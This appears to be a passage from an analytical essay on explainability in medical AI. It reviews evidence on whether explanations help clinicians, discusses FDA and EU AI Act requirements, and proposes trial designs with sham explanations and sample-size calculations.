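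There are other ways to learn about a single prediction. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users get the model's output for different inputs. The nurse does this by entering a normal temperature to see whether the sepsis alert persists, and the result comes directly from the model, not from an approximation of it. Ghassemi argued in the talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data is limited. A warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data would help them know this without explaining the prediction.

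### Consent, objections and responsibility

Doctors may need a model's reasons to make decisions with patients, as well as to catch errors. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque model recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with cancer. Her doctor can describe the side effects and say how accurate the model is, but can't say why it ranks this operation above the alternatives. Holm argues that doctor and patient then lack information they need to decide together. Holm limits the claim to such shared decisions and allows that validation alone may justify others.

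The example is a good argument for giving the woman reasons, but a list of feature scores would hardly provide them. She would not learn from "tumour size, age, family history" how much each operation would reduce her risk, or what she would give up by choosing a smaller one. Those answers come from studies of patients who had the different operations.

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, reach a similar conclusion about patients' questions in general. (This is a different Holm.) They list 11 questions that a patient might reasonably ask about a diagnosis made with AI advice. Only one is an outright request for an explanation of the advice. Others concern what alternatives the doctor considered, whether the system is racially biased and who developed it. Ploug and Holm say such questions come from three kinds of concern.

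| Patient's concern | What would address it |
|---|---|
| How certain the diagnosis is | The accuracy of the AI's advice, and why the doctor followed or rejected it |
| Surprise at the diagnosis | Why the evidence does not support the diagnosis the patient expected |
| Suspicion that something went wrong | How developers and doctors ensure reliable results, and a way to contest this one, perhaps through a second opinion |

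LIME and SHAP score the inputs to a single prediction, so the claim that current methods mostly describe how a system classifies patients in general is overstated. But patients could not learn from these scores, even if they were perfect, why their doctor agreed with the model or whether the developer had a conflict of interest.

Ploug and Holm conclude that an explanation from these methods will rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a result. One exception would be a factual mistake, such as the model relying on the result of a scan the patient never had. To notice such a mistake, the patient needs to see what information the model received, which a hospital can show without estimating how much each item affected the result.

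Consent raises a related problem. Amann and colleagues argue that using an opaque model without telling patients may undermine their autonomy. They add that a model designed to maximise survival may not suit someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. This is an important objection to relying on accuracy alone, because a model can be very accurate about an outcome that isn't the patient's priority. But the patient can learn the model's goal from its developers. At a minimum, Amann and colleagues want doctors to explain what information the model takes in, what it produces and how it learned from examples, all of which doctors could do for a black box.

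The doctor also remains responsible for the decision. Holm argues that doctors must understand the evidence they rely on, since they have to combine it with everything else they know about the patient. Amann and colleagues warn that doctors faced with a black box may follow it to avoid blame. Babic and colleagues reply that many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and reasonably rely on the regulator's approval and the scrutiny of other experts.

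That reply works for the general decision to use a model. It works less well when the model contradicts the doctor's findings, because a regulator's approval does not show which of them is right about this patient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The distinction makes sense if the doctor examines the patient and can give independent reasons for the final decision, but a patient whose doctor simply adopts the model's answer is hardly better off than with an autonomous system.

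### A new scanner or a new disease

Drugs can also work less well outside the trials that supported them, because patients in ordinary clinics are often older or have more illnesses. But doctors usually have some idea of what might matter, such as poor kidney function or another medicine. A model's accuracy may depend on things that no doctor would think to check. Amann and colleagues describe a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well there but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive-care patients.

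Validation supports using a model only in conditions like those of the test, and someone who does not know what the model responds to cannot be sure which conditions are alike. This limit is the most serious difference between models and drugs. Testing at each new hospital reduces the risk, and use outside Mount Sinai revealed the fault. But such testing can miss a shortcut that works at both the original hospital and the new one, such as patient positioning in the COVID-19 models. Conditions can also change after testing. Ghassemi warned in 2020 that a new disease could make a model's predictions wrong before anyone updated it.

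An accurate model can still be dangerous if doctors use it for the wrong decision. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but rated patients with asthma as lower risk than the general population. The prediction was right about past patients because doctors usually sent people with asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept many of them alive. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could safely go home, it might have withheld that treatment from patients who needed it.

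A defender of the comparison with drugs can rightly answer that the network had passed a test only of predicting deaths under standard care, and that nobody should have used it for anything else. But an accuracy test on past records would not have warned anyone that using it to guide admissions was dangerous. A trial of that use might have exposed the danger, but only by putting its patients at risk. Developers could have spotted the problem beforehand if they had seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk. This is a strong argument for examining models before trials begin, which Ghassemi also wants. It is a weaker argument for showing each clinician an explanation.

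Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, worries that opaque models may not work in new settings and may combine badly with clinicians' judgement. Grote considers post-hoc explanations, readable models and reliabilism (the view that a reliable record is enough to justify using a model), and finds readable models the most promising. The fetal-age and glaucoma studies give little sign that built-in explanations improve clinicians' decisions, so the case for readable models is stronger on the problem of new settings than on the problem of clinicians' judgement.

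In her talk, Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they were shown a clear formula than when they were given no explanation. Even a completely faithful formula can therefore make readers less vigilant.

### Taking the reasoning off the screen

Lack and colleagues apply the argument to language models. They would discourage asking a model to give users reasons for its output, though they accept that a model may reason internally to improve its accuracy. Their paper is conceptual and reports no new experiment.

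Lack and colleagues argue that step-by-step text makes a system seem to think, for example when the text describes revising an assumption in the light of new evidence. People don't defer to everyone who can think, but many users also believe that machines are more accurate than people, and the two impressions together can lead them to replace their own judgement with the model's. In one study the paper cites, explanations conflicted with known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also warn that users may take skill at one task as proof of general competence, when a model that detects pneumonia well may do badly on rarer lung diseases.

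Two of their objections would remain even if the text described the computation perfectly. First, a faithful explanation does not ensure that the reader will reject a wrong answer. Second, medical judgement has to draw on many sources of information besides the model's output.

However, the text can point a doctor to findings in the chart that they had missed, and hiding it would remove that benefit. Developers could instead list the relevant findings, each with a link to the record, and leave out the account of how the model supposedly weighed them. Researchers would have to test whether such a list keeps the benefit and avoids the deference. Lack and colleagues are open to this kind of evidence, since they object to treating a chain of thought as an explanation only until someone shows that it is faithful, useful and better at getting users to reject wrong answers.

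### Five better, six unchanged, two worse

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey of how explanations affect clinicians. It covers 45 studies, published between June 2013 and May 2025, in which at least 30 health professionals used AI advice. Thirteen of these studies measured performance with explanations. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse than AI advice without them.

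Counting these studies as votes, whether five to two in favour or eight to five against, is unreliable because it gives a study of 30 clinicians the same weight as one of several hundred and ignores the size of each effect. It also treats failure to find an effect as evidence that there was none. The six studies with "no effect" include the Michigan trial, which was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit from heat maps.

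Suppose three studies each find a gain of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 7. A count would record three failures. A meta-analysis, which combines the estimates, would calculate

pooled effect = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/SEᵢ²

where dᵢ is the effect in study i and SEᵢ its standard error, so that precise studies count more. The pooled gain is still 3 points, but the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 5.3, which is evidence of a benefit.

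The count from Jackson and colleagues is hard to reconcile with explanations having the same effect in every setting. If explanations always gave the same modest benefit and each study had a 40% chance of detecting it, about five of the 13 studies would report an improvement and eight no effect. That is close to the actual count, except that two studies found harm. Under the same assumption, only about one study in 8,000 would find statistically significant harm. The effect therefore probably varies between settings, although selective publication or differences in analysis could also have affected the count.

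The effect of explanations is likely to vary between studies. Jackson and colleagues counted as an explanation anything that a study's researchers described as explaining, supporting or clarifying the AI's decisions, so the 13 studies tested quite different displays. The studies also differed in how often the AI was wrong, which affects the result whenever an explanation makes clinicians more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. Even a meta-analysis would give a misleading average unless it pooled the results for right and wrong advice separately.

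Some of the studies did report results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. In three, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. One of these three and one other study found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept correct advice. In another two, explanations lowered trust when the advice was wrong. Lack and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that the evidence points only towards more acceptance of wrong advice, although lower trust does not always lead clinicians to reject it.

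Showing the model's uncertainty has not solved the problem either. One study in the review found that it improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain. In another, explanations helped experts when the AI's recommendations were uncertain but did not help non-experts.

### What trials have settled

The tests of heat maps, feature scores and written reasons support the premise that post-hoc explanations often fail to show how a model reached its prediction. There is weaker support for the premise that they mislead clinicians, because their effect on decisions seems to depend on how they are displayed, who uses them and how often the AI is wrong.

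The comparison with drugs also assumes that models have similar evidence behind them, and most do not. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI-based devices had reached the American market without a clinical trial. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real patient care. The rest were mainly surveys and laboratory simulations. In 12 of the 45 studies, the researchers made up the AI's advice, and only one study followed how clinicians' use of AI changed over time.

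An accuracy test cannot fill this gap, because an accurate model may not help the people who use it. Jackson and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors with access to a chatbot reasoned no better than those without, although the chatbot alone did better than the doctors. They also cite models in hospital use whose advice clinicians rejected when it conflicted with their own judgement, so patients' outcomes did not change. London may be right about what would justify using an unexplained model, but his argument does not justify using one that nobody has tested in this way.

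Studies of clinicians' accuracy cannot show whether patients are owed reasons. Jackson and colleagues included only studies of health professionals, so their review contains no evidence on how explanations affect patients. Researchers could test whether reasons help patients understand their options or notice mistakes in their records. It is a moral question whether patients have a right to reasons that do neither, and Holm, and Amann and colleagues, could be right about it even if every trial found that explanations made no difference to diagnosis.

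The demand for trials also applies to explanations. A heat map or a paragraph of reasons can change a clinician's decision, so a trial of the model without the explanation does not show how clinicians will perform when they see it. A hospital that accepts the comparison with drugs cannot assume, without a trial, that an explanation is helpful or harmless.

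## What human-factors testing of explanations should establish

Regulators could require manufacturers to test explanations on clinicians. They now ask mainly that users can understand a device and operate it without serious mistakes. No current rule specifically requires manufacturers to show that clinicians make better decisions with an explanation than without one.

### What regulators ask for

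The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with explanations most directly when it decides whether software counts as a medical device. By law, software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of them. The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images fails another criterion, so a chest X-ray model is a device however good its explanations are.

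One FDA example is a tool that analyzes patients' records and suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion partly because clinicians cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation. Adding an explanation could therefore help a developer move such a tool outside device regulation, even without evidence that clinicians use the explanation to review the advice. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check that they meet the criterion.

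The FDA still treats sepsis alerts as devices and includes them in its list of examples. It reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has still not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

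The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), revised in August, is the main document on device usability. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision changed definitions and terms but not what the FDA expects of a validation test. In the 2016 version, the FDA recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. They should use the final design in realistic conditions to perform every critical task, meaning one in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Testers should observe whether participants succeed instead of relying on their opinions.

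The same text ranks the ways of controlling a hazard. Removing it through design comes first, protective measures in the device come second, and information and training come last because they depend on what the user remembers. An explanation that relies on a nurse to notice an odd reason has much the same weakness. The FDA also wants manufacturers to test that their chosen measures deal with the hazard and create no new ones. So if a manufacturer counts an explanation as a safeguard against wrong advice, the agency already has grounds to ask whether it works. But a usability validation cannot show whether it does, because it has no comparison group working without the explanation.

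Separate guidance from May 2026 covers when manufacturers should send their test data to the FDA. Agency staff told a town hall that it would apply from 1 August (FDA, 2026). In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026) describes a step that was not in the draft. Even if a device involves critical tasks, its maker can now argue that the data are unnecessary because the interface has a long record of use, is simple or already has adequate risk controls. A manufacturer could try to justify not submitting a test by listing an untested explanation among those controls. Lenz expects reviewers to keep asking for results anyway.

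The FDA has not finalised its guidance on AI devices. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, has appendices on transparency and usability evaluation, and Henry and Forton (2026) call its treatment of human factors fairly extensive. DLA Piper (2025) emphasises the draft's aim that users and others should understand a device's logic and know how to interpret its outputs. This aim concerns comprehension more than better decisions. Taylor (2026) reports that the agency hopes to finalise the draft in the 2027 fiscal year. For devices that use generative AI, such as language models, the FDA (2026) has so far only published a discussion paper and asked for comments.

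Manufacturers in many countries follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering. The Johner Institute lists it among the standards the FDA recognises, and Research Collective notes that the FDA's August revision draws its definitions more directly from it. Under the standard, the manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies which uses could lead to harm, improves the interface through early tests and then evaluates the final version. This process applies to all kinds of devices, including software, and has no separate requirement for explanations.

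The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the problem more directly. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. The Act as adopted applied these duties to such devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028, so the date that applies depends on whether the proposal has become law.

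Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers a list of uses that includes emergency triage but not medical devices in general, and under the Act as adopted it was to apply from August 2026. None of the three articles requires a comparison of decisions made with and without an explanation. A manufacturer could meet the duty on automation bias with a warning in the manual, although a warning may do little to reduce the bias.

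### What users understand and what they do

A manufacturer that wants to count the list of top reasons on a sepsis alert as a safeguard first has to find out whether nurses interpret the list as intended. One test is to ask them whether correcting a faulty thermometer's reading would turn off the alert. If the screen shows only "temperature, blood pressure", the right answer is that the list doesn't provide enough information to tell. A nurse who answers "yes" is assuming something the list doesn't show. Other questions could check whether nurses think that treating the top reason would lower the patient's risk, or that an unlisted measurement must be normal.

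Testers should ask comprehension questions after nurses have made all their decisions, because the questions could prompt them to study a list they would otherwise ignore. The FDA has a similar concern about thinking aloud, which it accepts in early tests but not in validation because people do not normally talk their way through a task. Testers can also collect ratings after the decisions to find faults in the display, but they should not treat those ratings as evidence of benefit, since intensive-care doctors' ratings did not track their prescribing.

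Next, the explanation should make nurses follow right alerts more often and wrong ones less often, or improve one without worsening the other. To show this, testers need to randomize whether the alert comes with its explanation and report results separately for right and wrong alerts. A single accuracy figure would depend on how often the model was right in the test, as the break-even calculation for written reasons showed. For an estimate such as a dose or a fetal age, testers can use the reliance measure from the fetal-age study and the size of the final error.

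The test should use explanations that the software produces, including poor ones. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues left 19 studies out of their review because people had simulated the AI. Such studies can show how clinicians respond to a type of display, but a box that a person draws to stand in for the software's explanation is usually in a sensible place, and a real heat map may not be.

### Sham explanations

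Nurses may do better with an explanation for reasons unrelated to its content. An extra panel on the screen may make them pause or make the system look more trustworthy. To separate these effects from those of the content, a third group should see a sham explanation that looks real but carries no information about the case.

One way to make a sham explanation is to list the top reasons from another patient who received the same recommendation. The list should name the measurements but leave out their values. Otherwise a nurse could see that the values contradicted the chart, and the test would measure how well nurses spot clerical errors. The real explanation should have the same format, so that the two differ only in which reasons they list.

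The table shows four invented results for the share of wrong alerts that nurses follow. We assume they follow 80% of the correct alerts in every group.

| No explanation | Real explanation | Sham | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | The content helps nurses reject wrong alerts |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | Something else helps, such as the pause |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | Any explanation makes the alert more persuasive |
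| 30% | 30% | 40% | A bad explanation misleads, but the real one does not help |

The bottom row shows why a trial needs a group without explanations. A trial that compared only the real explanation with the sham would find a 10-point advantage and might report a success, even though the hospital would do just as well showing no explanation. The result in the second row would also be useful, because if the benefit comes from pausing, designers could ask the nurse to wait a few seconds before responding, without showing reasons that may be false.

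A sham explanation should look as plausible as the real one, unlike the shuffled explanations in the insulin study, which were all implausible. Before the trial, testers should have experts rate both kinds for plausibility, then match shams to real explanations with similar ratings.

Researchers should use sham explanations only in simulations, where no patient can be harmed. They should tell participants beforehand that some of the information may be unreliable, and afterwards which explanations were false.

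### Different users and conditions

A result from sepsis specialists may not hold for newly qualified nurses. The FDA treats groups as distinct when their characteristics would affect how they use a device, and it wants a sample from each. For an explanation, the important characteristic is whether the user can check the reasons it gives. A manufacturer that sells to both emergency departments and general wards should recruit from both and report the results separately.

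Tests should follow the order in which nurses will see the alert and make their judgement in the hospital. If nurses will see the alert as soon as they open the chart, asking for their own judgement first could make them more careful than they would be in practice. But without that first judgement, testers cannot tell who changed their mind. Testers could randomly choose half of the nurses in each group to give a first judgement, then compare the two halves. Another group working without the AI would show how often nurses reach the same wrong answer on their own.

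Testers can vary time pressure in the same way, by giving half the nurses a realistic time limit and interruptions from other patients. The FDA recommends including distractions and multi-tasking in a simulation if they might affect how people use the device. This is essential for sepsis alerts, because the agency doubts that clinicians have time to review them. A nurse who notices a strange reason in the list during a quiet 20-minute survey may never look at the list on a busy shift.

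A simulation can't show how clinicians will use explanations after a thousand alerts. The FDA asks testers to leave a gap of an hour to a day or more between training and validation, because people forget what they have learned. Habits take longer than that to form, and they could increase or eliminate the benefit of the explanations.

There are so few long-term studies that nobody can yet assume a benefit seen in a simulation will last. To find out, a hospital could show explanations with its sepsis alerts in some wards and only the alerts in others. Reviewers who had not seen the explanations would later decide which patients had sepsis. The hospital could then compare how nurses in the two groups of wards handled right and wrong alerts, in the first month and again after six months. Withholding the explanations is easier to justify than withholding an effective treatment, because their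 value is unproven.

### How many clinicians a test needs

Suppose nurses follow 30% of wrong alerts without an explanation, and the manufacturer wants to detect a fall to 20%. (The 30% is close to the rate at which radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong short answers.) The test should have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of this size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference in either direction if there is none. The number of decisions needed in each group is

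n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.20. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 291 decisions on wrong alerts in each group.

Nurses can each make several of these decisions, but one nurse's decisions tend to resemble each other, as the clinicians' did in the fetal-age study. If each nurse sees m wrong alerts and the correlation between any two of that nurse's decisions is ρ, the number of decisions has to rise by a factor of

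1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three wrong alerts per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2. Each group then needs 291 × 1.2 = 349 decisions, or about 117 nurses. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of nurses to about 155.

Showing each nurse more wrong alerts reduces the number of nurses, but with diminishing returns.

| Wrong alerts per nurse | Nurses per group (correlation 0.1) |
|---|---|
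| 1 | 291 |
| 3 | 117 |
| 6 | 73 |
| 12 | 51 |

Including more wrong alerts makes the test less realistic. With three wrong alerts among 20, the system is 85% accurate, but with 12, nurses would soon learn to ignore it. The three should come from a large pool of the model's real errors, with different nurses seeing different ones. Otherwise, the result might hold only for those three patients.

The same nurses would also each judge 17 correct alerts. If they followed about 80% of them, the trial could estimate the difference in this rate between two groups to within about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a large drop in how often nurses follow correct alerts, which could cancel the benefit of catching more errors.

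The table shows some things that a usability validation with 15 users can do well. Its bottom row assumes three wrong alerts per user and a correlation of 0.1.

| What the test has to detect | Chance with 15 users | Chance with 117 users per group |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the display that misleads 20% of users, seen at least once | 96% | Over 99% |
| A fault that misleads 5% of users, seen at least once | 54% | Over 99% |
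| A fall from 30% to 20% in following wrong alerts | 17%, if there is also a comparison group of 15 | 80% |

If a colour scale is confusing, a test with 15 nurses will probably reveal it. But if none of them makes a particular mistake, the true rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% limit). The test would also show whether nurses commonly follow wrong alerts, since a 30% rate would produce 13 or 14 such decisions out of 45. However, the manufacturer could not tell whether the explanation had made this problem better or worse. With 15 nurses in each of two groups, a comparison would probably detect an improvement only if the rate fell from 30% to about 6%.

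Detecting an effect half as large, a fall from 30% to 25%, would take about 500 nurses per group instead of 117. Detecting a 10-point difference in the explanation's benefit between specialists and general staff would take roughly four times the original number. A single trial is therefore unlikely to settle how an explanation works for every kind of user, and a manufacturer should say in advance which comparison matters most.

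### Eight sleep scorers at their usual task

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, tested explanations on a task the participants do professionally. Eight sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings from a German clinic. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. A deep network suggested where arousals began. Scorers saw its suggestions either from the start or only after marking arousals on their own, to check their work. With each timing, they worked once with the suggestions alone and once with explanations, which included a confidence curve, the network's decision threshold and feature scores for each suggestion.

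The study by Kraft and colleagues is much closer to practice than a survey of short vignettes because the scorers used working software on ordinary patients' data. Their unaided marks provided a baseline. Kraft and colleagues also measured the total count of arousals, the figure doctors use.

The main result is that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. The table shows where this figure comes from. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as scorers find more true arousals and mark fewer false ones.

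| AI used as a check | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers with AI (average F1) | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| AI alone (F1) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Scorers' F1 divided by the AI's | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The 30% is the rise in the bottom row. The scorers' own F1 rose by only 13%, and the rest of the increase comes from the AI's lower score on the recording in the right-hand column. Kraft and colleagues divided by the AI's score to allow for differences in difficulty between recordings, but this also raises the scorers' result on any recording where the AI did badly.

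Each condition used a single recording, the same one for all eight scorers, so even the 13% may reflect the recording instead of the explanations. When scorers had help from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with explanations (0.54) than without (0.58), but these two conditions also used different recordings. Kraft and colleagues varied the order of the conditions but kept each recording tied to one condition. Rotating the four recordings through the four conditions would have separated the effect of the explanations from that of the recordings without any extra scoring.

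The results also depend on which marks count as correct. The figures above use the clinic's original marks as the standard. The AI was trained on those marks too, so a scorer who copied it would tend to score well. Kraft and colleagues built a second standard from the marks that the scorers and the clinic had made without AI. On that standard, the average F1 was 0.57 both with and without AI help. With help, scorers found an average of about 64 of the 76 agreed arousals, up from 51, but their false marks rose from about 56 to 91. Kraft and colleagues conclude that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones.

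This second standard is slightly biased against the AI because it is partly based on the scorers' unaided marks. The scorers also agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so any consensus is unreliable. Even so, they added more marks when they had explanations than when they did not, and seldom deleted any, as we would expect if explanations made the suggestions more persuasive. Showing sham feature scores while leaving the confidence curve unchanged would have helped to test whether the content of the scores mattered.

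Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. Most preferred having the AI's help from the start, which was faster, but their arousal counts were closer to the clinic's when they used the AI as a check.

### A separate test of faithfulness

The sleep study also has a result that watching scorers could not explain. Under the professional guidelines, an arousal must be visible in the recording of brain activity, but in the chart summarising each signal's importance to the network, abdominal movement, pulse and chest movement scored highest. The network may rely on changes in breathing and heart rate that accompany arousals. Or the chart may be wrong, since Kraft and colleagues calculated the scores against a baseline of random noise, which they acknowledged might distort the scores for some signals.

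They saw unfaithful explanations as a chance to find out whether scorers would notice them. They would first need to test the network, because only that can establish which explanations are unfaithful. They could replace the breathing signals with those from a quiet stretch of the same night and see whether the suggestions disappeared, then do the same with the brain signals.

A trial with clinicians cannot replace this test of faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions if it looks odd when the model is wrong. If that link is peculiar to the patients in the trial, it could disappear at another hospital. Faithfulness also matters for the legal argument, because a nurse who reads a plausible paragraph about fever has not reviewed the basis for an alert that depended on the timing of a lactate test.

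For the sepsis list, the technical test could have two parts. Engineers would take several hundred records and compare how much the score changes when they replace the top-listed measurement with a typical value and when they replace an unlisted one. They would also train a copy of the network to depend on a known shortcut, such as the timing of lactate tests, and check whether the shortcut appeared in the list. They should decide what counts as a pass before they see the results, and repeat the test whenever they retrain the model. The test needs computing time but no clinicians, so it makes sense to do it first.

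An explanation that fails the technical test but helps clinicians in a trial could still be worth showing. The manufacturer should then label it as a prompt to check the chart, because describing it as the model's reasons would be false.

### Cost, auditors and patients

Manufacturers will object that few of them can afford such a trial. It needs about 351 clinicians, split into groups that see no explanation, the real one or a sham. At the €300 Kraft and colleagues paid each scorer, the fees would come to about €105,000. The Michigan trial enrolled 457 clinicians, so recruiting on this scale is possible, but it is much harder in a small specialty. Many sleep scorers refused to join the study by Kraft and colleagues, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise.

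A manufacturer can avoid the cost by not counting the explanation as a safeguard. It would then have to control wrong advice another way, such as by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong, and test that method instead. It would still need to check that the explanation does no serious harm. Companies that use the same display for similar tasks could share a trial, as long as each ran the technical test on its own model. In a small specialty, a trial would need fewer clinicians if each worked on some cases with explanations and on others without.

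Some explanations are meant for auditors, who look for faults in the model, rather than for clinicians. A trial of bedside decisions would not show whether these explanations help. The natural test is to give auditors a set of models, some with planted faults, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise, with and without the explanations. The test needs many models as well as many auditors. Faithfulness matters even more here than at the bedside, because an auditor who trusts a false explanation may approve a faulty model for every patient.

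Explanations for patients need a separate test. The FDA distinguishes lay users from professionals, and it treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device even if its explanations are perfect. A trial could measure whether patients understand their options, notice mistakes in the record the model used, or know how to contest a result. Even if patients have a right to reasons regardless of these benefits, an explanation that is false or that the patient cannot understand does not fulfill that right. Testing comprehension and faithfulness is therefore necessary even when an explanation is not meant to improve a decision.
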